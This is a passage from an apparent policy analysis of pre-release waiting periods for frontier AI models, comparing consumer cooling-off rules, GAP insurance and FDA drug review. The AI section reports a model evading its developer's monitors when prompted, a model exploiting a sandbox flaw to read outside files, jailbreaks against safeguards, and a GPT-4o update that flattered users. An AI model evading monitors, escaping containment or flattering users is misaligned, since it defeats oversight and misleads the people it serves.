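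Buyers may also become committed to a choice once they have made it. Studies at racetracks have found that bettors rate a horse more highly after picking it. In an experiment where people were given either a coffee mug or a candy bar at random, about nine in ten refused to swap theirs for the other. Someone who has just signed a contract for a new kitchen has more reason than they did to favor what they have, because they chose it.

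Buyers also often learn nothing new about the product during the cooling-off period. In the 1981 consumer survey, 82% of buyers received the product only after the three days were over, so they couldn't try it before deciding whether to cancel. Sellers often delayed delivery to avoid the risk of getting used goods back.

Finally, most buyers may have been happy with their purchase. In the same survey, 78% were very satisfied, and only seven people had been dissatisfied before the product arrived. Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that the FTC had written a rule for a problem that hardly existed. He may have been right, but satisfaction is weak evidence of a good purchase, because people who need to believe they chose well will also say they are satisfied.

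All four explanations predict a cancellation rate near zero, so the rate doesn't show which is correct. Researchers could find out by running experiments that change one feature of the rule at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | The contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it on the third day | Far more contracts end than under a right to cancel |
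| Commitment | Half of the buyers sign before the wait and half after it, and everyone must confirm at the end | Those who signed before the wait go ahead more often |
| No new information | Half of the buyers receive the product during the wait | Those who have the product cancel more often |
| Satisfaction | The seller phones every buyer on the third day and offers to cancel at no cost | Hardly anyone accepts, and few regret the purchase a year later |

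In 1970, the National Consumer Law Center proposed a change similar to the one in the first row. Under its model law, people who bought from a seller in their own home would have owed nothing until they sent written confirmation.

Retail returns offer some indirect evidence on whether having more information leads buyers to change their minds. American shoppers returned 8.77% of retail sales in 2012, a much higher rate than most of Sovern's sellers reported, and shoppers have the product in hand when they decide whether to keep it. But retail returns include unwanted gifts and fraud, and returning a sweater is easier than cancelling a roofing contract.

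### The pause before buying GAP insurance

The British rule reverses the effect of doing nothing. When a car is stolen or written off, guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the difference between what ordinary motor insurance pays and what the owner paid for the car or still owes on it. Most people buy it from the dealer along with the car. The FCA found that insurers paid out only about £10 in claims for every £100 in premiums, and that 59% of the dealers' customers hadn't thought about buying it before the day of the sale. Since September 2015, dealers have had to give customers written information, including that they can buy the cover elsewhere, and then wait two clear days before completing the sale.

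Brauner, Charles and colleagues measured the effect for the FCA in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (2018). They collected sales records from 41 firms for two years on either side of the change. They compared GAP sales with sales of tyre and alloy wheel insurance, which the rule didn't cover and which had followed a similar trend. They estimated that dealers' GAP sales were 16 to 23% lower than they would have been without the rule.

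The estimate relies heavily on that comparison. Dealers' actual GAP sales fell by only 6% in the first year and then recovered most of the loss, so the central estimate of 19% implies that sales would otherwise have grown by 15% or more. That is possible, because more people were buying cars on credit. But a salesperson who can't sell GAP insurance on the day might push wheel insurance harder instead, which would make the comparison exaggerate the effect of the pause.

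Most of the lost customers seem to have bought no GAP insurance. Before the change, the FCA predicted from a survey of buyers that 22.5% of dealers' sales would move to separate sellers and 10% would disappear. But switching explains at most 8 to 13% of the estimated fall, even though the separate sellers charged less than half as much on average.

Some people did reconsider. In a 2018 survey of car buyers, 45% of customers who bought GAP insurance from dealers had shopped around, up from 17% in 2014, although the two surveys recruited people differently. Brauner and colleagues also looked at a small group of people who had intended to buy GAP insurance, remembered a delay and ended up without it. About 40% of them said they had changed their minds during the process.

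The pause, though, was introduced together with the written information, and the sales figures can't separate their effects. Inertia may also have stopped some sales, because customers who still wanted the policy had to complete the purchase later. The figures therefore don't show that a fifth of buyers thought better of the purchase. Brauner and colleagues accept that the rule may have put off people who valued the insurance correctly, and they don't know how many.

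Even so, a fall of roughly 19% is much larger than a cancellation rate that is usually under 1%. The products and countries differ, and the British customers received extra information, but inertia probably explains a good part of the gap. Doing nothing leaves a signed sale in place but prevents one that the buyer still has to complete.

The pause did little to improve the product. Dealers' prices were only 2 to 3% lower than they would have been without the pause. Some years later, insurers with 80% of the market agreed with the FCA to suspend sales over concerns about poor value, as Wallace reports in *What the FCA's deal with GAP insurers could mean for the motor insurance market*.

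### An hour to think

None of this isolates the effect of thinking time. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) came closer, with three experiments that controlled both when people learned their options and when they could choose.

In one experiment, 122 online workers each earned $20 for counting the zeros in tables of digits. They split the work between two one-hour periods. They could do 40 tables in the first hour or postpone some or all of them, which usually meant doing more in total, up to 60. Postponing was therefore usually the short-sighted choice.

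One group chose as soon as they saw the options. Another saw the options, waited an hour and then chose. A third group waited an hour, then saw the options and chose immediately.

The workers who had an hour to consider the options assigned about 35 tables to the earlier period, compared with 30 for those who chose immediately. They also decided to do everything early in 73% of their choices, compared with 46%. The workers who waited without knowing the options did no better than those who hadn't waited, so the hour had a visible effect, and a fairly large one, only when workers knew what they would be choosing between.

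The chance to make a sensible plan while the work was still an hour off explains at most some of the wait's effect. Imas and colleagues tested this by having a fourth group choose immediately for work that would start an hour later. That group shifted only about a quarter as many tables to the earlier period as the group that waited.

The online workers might have asked somebody for advice during the hour, so Imas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and conversation. The wait again led people to do more of the work early, by 14%. It didn't improve their scores on a surprise reasoning test, so they had probably been thinking about this particular choice rather than becoming more careful in general.

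The third experiment took place at a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its 258 participants received a coupon worth one bag of flour, plus another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. When customers could use the coupon at once, 25% took the single bag. When they had to wait a day before it became valid, 9% took one bag at the first opportunity. The result is less clear than the others because customers who could redeem immediately were already in the shop, while everyone else had to come back.

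These are small experiments with low stakes, but they show that waiting can improve a choice even without new facts, which the laboratory participants had no way to get. Some participants seem to have used the time to solve a problem they were still stuck on, rather than to calm down as an angry gun buyer might.

### Learning by trying the product

The economic case for a right to cancel depends on the buyer learning about the product. Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, model a trade-off between letting buyers find out what a product is like and protecting sellers from the loss of value when goods come back used. They conclude that the right has a plausible economic basis, at least as a default rule that applies unless the buyer and seller agree otherwise. They also point out that American merchants often offer returns when no law requires it.

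This argument works only if the buyer has the product before the cooling-off period ends. For goods, the EU's 14-day period starts on delivery, so the buyer can try them. The FTC's three-day period starts with the sale, and in 1981 most buyers were still waiting for the product when the period ended.

One objection is that sellers will raise prices to pay for the right. If a share *q* of buyers return the product and each return costs the seller *d*, the seller has to recover

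*q* × *d* / (1 − *q*)

from every sale that stands. If 10% of buyers return something and each return costs £20, that comes to £2.22 per remaining customer. At 1% it is 20p. A right that many people use therefore costs everyone more, including those who would never return anything. American cooling-off rules have been cheap by comparison. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little, which is what one would expect if hardly anyone uses it.

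Sellers can also ask buyers to waive the right. That may suit someone who is certain and wants the work to start right away, but a salesperson who can talk people into a contract can probably talk them into a waiver too. One business told Sovern's team that it explains to customers how they can "nullify their right to cancel" and have the job begin immediately, and Sovern wondered whether this was legal.

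A mandatory wait before a purchase reduces the cost of returned goods for sellers, but it delays buyers who have already made up their minds. A 1974 law known as RESPA made American home buyers wait at least twelve days after receiving certain disclosures before they could complete the purchase. Some waited much longer, and angry buyers mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game, chanting "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law, and by 2013 the rules required a wait of only one business day.

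### When idle time changes a decision

A waiting period can affect what people decide even if they don't have to learn or do anything during it, but mostly if they haven't already decided. The people in Imas and colleagues' experiments knew their options, hadn't chosen yet and had no earlier answer to defend. GAP insurance customers hadn't signed a contract, and had to act again if they wanted the policy. People with a right to cancel had already decided, and their contract went ahead unless they cancelled it.

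An AI company that has already promised its customers a launch date looks more like a buyer who has already signed a contract. A waiting period without testing is more likely to affect the decision if the company's leaders haven't yet seriously considered whether to release the model. How often that is the case depends on how they make these decisions.

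## Are AI release decisions rushed, and would a delay change them?

Frontier developers largely decide for themselves when to release a model. Governments and outside testers often examine it first, but the company usually has no duty to act on what they find. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), objects that the public is at the mercy of a private company "grading its own homework". But a company can assess its own model without rushing, so a waiting period helps only if companies now decide too early and would decide differently with more time.

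### How a company decides

The large developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each level of ability requires. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. When OpenAI launches a major model, it also publishes a system card, a long report on its tests and their results.

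Developers usually respond to a worrying result by adding safeguards rather than cancelling the launch. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted the model's checkpoints, monitored internal use, paused any work that didn't comply with the new controls, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

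OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6.2 in November. It found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving help they should refuse. It changed which high-risk requests the models would turn down and went ahead with the launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company for reporting this plainly but thinks the change only partly fixed the problem.

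The company's own staff also judge how serious a result is. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and released the model. That may well have been right, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

If this is how companies respond to evidence, a waiting period is more likely to add a safeguard than to stop a release.

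Companies make release decisions quickly and often. OpenAI released or updated models five times between September 3 and November 17, 2026, 15 to 22 days apart. These included an October 7 update, described in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), and the October 26 release of GPT-6.1 Terra, covered in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). Some of these were minor and needed less testing than a new flagship, but every gap was shorter than the 20 business days (about four weeks) in the EU's Code of Practice.

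Rival companies have released models within days of each other. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and said that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). In November, GPT-6.2 followed Fable 5.2 by eight days. The companies are probably racing, but two companies that release models this often will sometimes do so in the same week by chance. The dates alone also can't show whether either company cut its testing short.

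### How long outside testers get

The time that companies give outside testers is better evidence. The first five rows of the table come from miclchen's list of testing periods published in system cards and testers' reports. For newer models, METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, and METR had the same time with Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, reports the longest recent period in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for several kinds of danger.

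| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
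| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days, from first access to final report |

All of these periods are shorter than 20 business days. Testers of some earlier models had longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and gave testers access to versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before release. Testing periods seem to have shrunk and then recovered a little. But the table compares different testers doing different work, and developers often don't publish the length of testing, so the undisclosed periods could be longer or shorter. Google said outside groups had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, but it doesn't seem to have published a figure for Gemini 4.

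The record is also only partial for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. METR dates its observations to September 23, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release nearly seven weeks later, on November 9. Anthropic therefore had a version of the model that its own staff could test for at least that long before release. METR tested an early snapshot, so these dates don't show that outsiders had the finished model for seven weeks.

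A count of days can also make the testing sound more thorough than it was. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. Apollo expected designing the right experiments to take a long time and decided not to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

Outside testers sometimes lack access to a model rather than time to test it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision caused concern in the British government. Even a 60-day hold wouldn't help AISI test a model if the company didn't give it access.

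Nor does a shortage of testing time prove that a release was premature, because more days might have turned up nothing that mattered.

The release of GPT-5.5 may well have been premature. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that got around the model's safeguards against cyber misuse in general, not just for one request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. Hashim accepts that the fix may have worked, but AISI couldn't properly check the final version before OpenAI released it. Since the first jailbreak took six hours to find, another attempt would probably have needed days, not months, so a short delay could have given AISI time to test the fix.

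By contrast, OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra before release after an outside tester found a problem. SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported the problem within four days. DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests asks a model for help evading those checks. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The final report was completed on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

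The filters had blocked all of these requests throughout, so the change only restored a second layer of protection. That layer still mattered, because a user might get past the filters or have permission to work without them. The change happened on an ordinary commercial schedule, with no law requiring a wait. The first premise, that release decisions are rushed, is therefore true of only some releases, and those may have needed only another week or two.

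### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The best-documented release mistake was an update to an existing model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it had launched in ChatGPT a year earlier, and the new version agreed with users far too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

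Several changes that had each looked beneficial probably combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so the signal rewarded flattery. It also weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. Although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, its release process had no test for sycophancy.

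The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the old version, which took about 24 hours.

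### Whether more days would have stopped it

Suppose the law had required OpenAI to hold the update for 30 days. If the company had simply continued its A/B test, it would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Write *q* for how helpful the new version really was, and *b* for the extra approval it won through flattery. The average rating then settles near

*q* + *b*,

with a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of users *n* grows. Four times as many users would halve the random error, but *b* would stay exactly the same size. More data of this kind can't reveal a fault that the users themselves enjoy.

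A wait might have helped indirectly. With two more weeks, the expert testers might have worked out what was bothering them, and the researchers studying emotional reliance might have turned their work into a test. But the wait alone wouldn't have made them do either.

A different decision rule would have stopped the update without a waiting period. Testers had already shared their doubts with the people in charge, who gave more weight to the quantitative results. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks this was OpenAI's biggest mistake. OpenAI seems to agree, because it promised to block future launches based on testers' impressions of problems such as deception or personality issues, even when the A/B results look good.

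A few days of public use exposed the problem, and a hold would have prevented that use. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early, which could provide similar evidence at lower risk. A law on new frontier models might not have covered the update, because OpenAI expected it to be "fairly subtle". A law covering every change would have needed an exception for Sunday night's emergency fix.

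### Whether companies have impulses

Cooling-off periods work best when the motive for an act is short-lived, the act can't be undone, and there is no quick substitute for it. Frontier model releases don't fit these conditions well.

The main problem is that a company's motives for releasing a model do not fade in a month. It expects revenue, has rivals and has already spent a great deal on training. Competition may intensify as rivals use the time to catch up, and the company may feel more committed to its investment once staff have also spent weeks preparing the launch. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its ability in cyberattacks, according to The Next Web (2026), but still released it later in the year, with improved safeguards. In September, the company pulled the release of GPT-6.1, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*,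 because of security concerns and not because it had lost interest while waiting.

A waiting period is more useful before a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them once others have copied them. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. A company that can't sell a model during a waiting period can often still use it internally.

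One release decision does resemble an impulse. A company might respond to a rival's announcement by dropping its last tests to launch a week earlier. A 30-day hold would prevent this, even if the company remained just as eager to compete, because its earliest release date would depend on when it had registered the model.

### A wait that applies to everyone

Advocates of waiting periods can agree that commercial pressure doesn't fade, and reasonably argue that a wait that applies to every developer works by removing the deadline that creates the pressure.

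Let *g* be the value a company places on another week of testing, *c* the direct cost of that week, and *r* what it would lose to rivals by waiting alone. Without a rule, the company tests for longer only if

*g* > *c* + *r*.

If the company's rivals must wait too, *r* largely disappears and the company would accept the extra week whenever *g* > *c*. A common rule therefore matters most when a company would like more time but would lose too much by being the only one to take it. Anthropic may be in this position, since the wait it adopted alone is much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for everyone.

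*r* can be large. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's top public model for only 75 days before GPT-6.2 replaced it. A company that waited 60 days on its own could lose most of a model's time at the frontier. If every company waited, the replacements would arrive later too.

This is the strongest argument for a mandatory wait, but companies would still race to finish and register their models, because registering a week earlier would let them release a week earlier. After registration that pressure would be gone, and testers could use the waiting period without delaying the release. But if a changed model had to start a new 30-day wait, a company in OpenAI's position with GPT-6.2 would have a reason to leave a fault alone, or to add an outside filter instead of fixing the model.

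The other part of the reply is that a delay gives people who disagree with a launch time to object. Employees need time to write down their objections and find colleagues who share them, and directors have to hear about a decision before they can question it or call a special meeting. If a board meets every 90 days, a 14-day wait has about a 16% chance of including a regular meeting, and a 60-day wait has about a 67% chance.

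The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is the classic case of a safety objection made under a deadline. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket boosters, advised against flying because the boosters' rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers objected, and after a private discussion of about half an hour, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The seals failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

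A delay of a few days might have saved the Challenger crew, because the weather could have warmed up. It might also have given the engineers time to take their objection to more senior people at NASA, who didn't know about it. But one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in a memo six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe, and the shuttle had kept flying. Besides time, the engineers needed someone who had the authority to stop the launch and would listen to them and take their side.

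## Learning by waiting: what drug testing and approval show

Drug companies wait years to sell a new medicine because some harms appear only after many patients have taken it, or after patients have taken it for a long time. Medicine is therefore a good place to study when a delay produces evidence and when that evidence changes a decision.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may test a drug on people and later whether it may sell it. Three phases of trials take place between those decisions. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and tests how the body processes the drug and which doses people can tolerate. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, enough to get some idea of whether it works and to find the common side effects. Phase 3 typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing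 treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.

Even the last phase includes few people compared with the number who may eventually take the drug. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, most pivotal trials the FDA relies on enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

### The rule of three

A drug might cause liver failure even if no one in its trial had it. In 1983 the statistician James Hanley published a simple way to work out how common such a side effect could be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the method to surgeons.

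If a harm affects a proportion *r* of patients, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely it is that everyone escapes. The upper limit is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *r* the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r*. So the limit is

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

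If none of 3,000 patients who take a drug suffers a particular harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate of that harm is no higher than 1 in 1,000. But if two million people then took the drug, as many as 2,000 of them could still be harmed.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the series.

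The table applies the rule to typical numbers of people at each stage. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000.

| Stage | People | Highest rate consistent with no cases | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 60 | 1 in 20 | 0.6% |
| Phase 2 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 3% |
| Phase 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| On sale | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Almost 100% |

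The last row is too optimistic, because nobody examines every patient once a drug is on sale. A doctor who sees one case of liver failure may blame a virus rather than the drug.

### Harms that appear slowly

The rule of three assumes that anyone the drug is going to harm will show it before the trial ends. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of cases that appear within time *t* of the first dose. A trial of that length can then rule out only rates above about

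3 / (*n* × *F*(*t*)).

If half of the cases of a harm appear within six months, a six-month trial of 3,000 patients that finds none can't rule out a rate of 1 in 500. If no cases appear that early, the trial sets no limit on the rate, and it would have to run longer because adding patients wouldn't help.

The FDA's 2009 guidance *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* describes several harms that developed slowly. Fialuridine, an experimental hepatitis drug, destroyed cells' ability to produce energy, and patients' organs failed over months. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, blocked the flow of bile, which over many months caused liver damage that was sometimes fatal, especially in elderly patients. A four-week trial in healthy young volunteers would probably have missed both harms.

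### A mild sign of a rare harm

Trials can sometimes show signs of a harm that is too rare to appear in them directly. Most drugs withdrawn because of liver damage had caused death or a transplant in at most 1 in 10,000 patients. A typical application for approval covers 1,000 to 3,000 people, so it would usually include no such cases, but it might include several patients with a milder injury.

Doctors look at two blood tests. One measures enzymes that leak out of damaged liver cells, and the other measures bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver removes. Doctors can't conclude much from raised enzymes alone, because aspirin and statins can cause them too. But if enzymes are well above normal, bilirubin is more than twice the normal limit and nothing else explains it, the liver has lost some of its ability to function. The FDA calls this pattern Hy's Law, after the liver specialist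 Hyman Zimmerman, and estimates that a drug that causes it will cause fatal or transplant-level injury about a tenth as often.

A drug that destroys the liver of 1 patient in 10,000 should therefore produce the milder pattern in about 1 in 1,000. If 3,000 people take the drug in trials, there is a 95% chance of at least one such case and an 80% chance of at least two. The FDA considers two cases highly predictive of severe injuries once more people take the drug.

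Trials of dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, produced two such cases among about 1,000 people, which led the FDA not to approve it. A study in Portugal, where the drug was already on sale, found fatal liver injuries. For tasosartan, another blood pressure drug, a single case led regulators to ask for a much larger trial database, and the company gave up on the drug.

Bromfenac, a painkiller, and troglitazone, a diabetes drug, both went on sale despite warning signs in their trials, and severe liver injuries followed. More time in trials would not necessarily have helped, because doctors had seen relevant evidence before the drugs reached the market.

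### What emerged after approval

Doctors and regulators learn a lot about a drug after it goes on sale. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that 32% had a later safety event. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) breaks these events down into 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label), 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals over a median follow-up of 11.7 years.

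Most of these events don't mean that approval was a mistake. Doctors can still prescribe a drug that gets a boxed warning, but they may choose patients more carefully or order extra blood tests. Withdrawals are much rarer, though some lists show a higher rate than this one. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 later came off the market for safety reasons. The percentage didn't change noticeably over that period.

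The events also took a long time to appear. *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* puts the median time to regulatory action at four years. An older study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that only half of new boxed warnings came within a drug's first seven years on sale.

Cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, tend to need changes sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* counted later safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs (69%), with a median of 2.2 years to the first. The count includes routine additions to the warnings section of the label, so it isn't comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32%.

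The evidence accumulated because large numbers of people were taking the drugs, so it doesn't show that regulators should hold every drug for another four years. Four years in which nobody took the drugs would have produced none of it. A longer wait helps only if more people take the drug during it, in a larger or longer trial.

### Approvals just before a deadline

There is also some evidence on what happens when regulators have less time. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline, which limits how long a review should take rather than setting a minimum wait. The deadline was six months for the most important drugs and twelve months for the rest. Congress shortened the twelve-month deadline to ten in 1997.

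In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the finding and the data behind it.

Carpenter admitted mistakes in the data but stood by the conclusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems (about 13 drugs), compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it would not be if four of the 13 turned out to be errors.

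In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data. They first showed that the deadlines affected when the FDA acted. Among important drugs still awaiting a decision, the monthly approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

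They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is especially uncertain.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After correcting the data and adding those variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had also criticised the 2008 study on the FDA's behalf, so neither side was neutral.

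Downing and colleagues provide a partly separate test, because many of the drugs are the same. They found that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved near a deadline (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many events as the others. If speed alone made reviews worse, the drugs reviewed fastest should have had the most safety events.

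The most likely explanation is that easy applications finish early and difficult ones take until close to the deadline. Difficult applications may involve riskier drugs, which would have more safety events even after an unhurried review. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and the association remained. This comparison is better, but it can't rule out every difference between drugs from different decades.

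Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for information in FDA reviews that could have predicted later problems. They found little apart from an existing boxed warning or priority status. If a problem isn't visible in the file, reviewers won't find it by reading the file for two more months. However, the study could only test information that is easy to quantify, and an experienced reviewer may notice things that are not.

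Carpenter and colleagues suggest that time could also matter because, near a deadline, the FDA may cut short the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks. A few more weeks might then lead to better warnings for doctors, even if the FDA approved the drug either way. Deadlines may well have made some approvals worse, but the evidence doesn't justify confidence in an effect as large as the 2012 estimates.

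### What slow approval costs

Slow reviews also harm patients. Deaths that occur while a useful drug is under review don't appear in any report of its side effects, so they attract less attention than deaths caused by a dangerous drug. Patient groups were among those who wanted faster reviews. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

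Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, tried to compare the benefits of this change with its harms. They converted the estimated economic gains from earlier access to drugs under PDUFA into the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

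They call this an extreme upper bound because it assumes that PDUFA caused every one of these withdrawals and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even under these pessimistic assumptions, the gains are at least three times the losses.

But the upper bound of 56,000 covers only drugs that were withdrawn. Withdrawals were three of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues found, and a drug can injure many people before it gets a stronger warning. If faster reviews led to weaker warnings, as Carpenter and colleagues suspect, the upper bound would leave out that harm. The margin is also narrower in money terms. Philipson and Sun put the gain from faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost in reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest estimate of the gain is only slightly above the highest estimate of the cost.

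Congress also used PDUFA's fees to pay for more staff, so the FDA could do some of the same work in fewer months. PDUFA was probably good for patients overall, but it doesn't show that cutting review time is harmless when the number of reviewers stays the same.

### Thirty days before the first human trial

Drug companies face a much shorter wait before they can test a new drug on people. They must send the FDA an application that includes the results of animal studies, details of how they make the drug and a plan for the trial. *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the trial to begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application. The FDA can stop the trial by imposing a clinical hold, or let it start sooner by notifying the company.

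If the FDA does nothing, the trial goes ahead on day 30. The rule resembles a pre-release hold in this respect, but it isn't strictly a waiting period, because the FDA can end the wait early. The rule makes the company wait and also sets a deadline for the FDA.

The 30-day wait is useful even if no new facts about the drug emerge, because people outside the company can read its existing data and stop the trial if they find a problem. For example, a toxicologist might notice that the planned first dose is too close to one that injured animals.

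The hold only works if it takes effect quickly. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA describes a request that most holds take effect only after a company has exhausted its appeals. The FDA explained that it had designed the procedure for reviewers with little time to decide. If each appeal lasted several months, volunteers could receive the drug long before the FDA could stop the trial.

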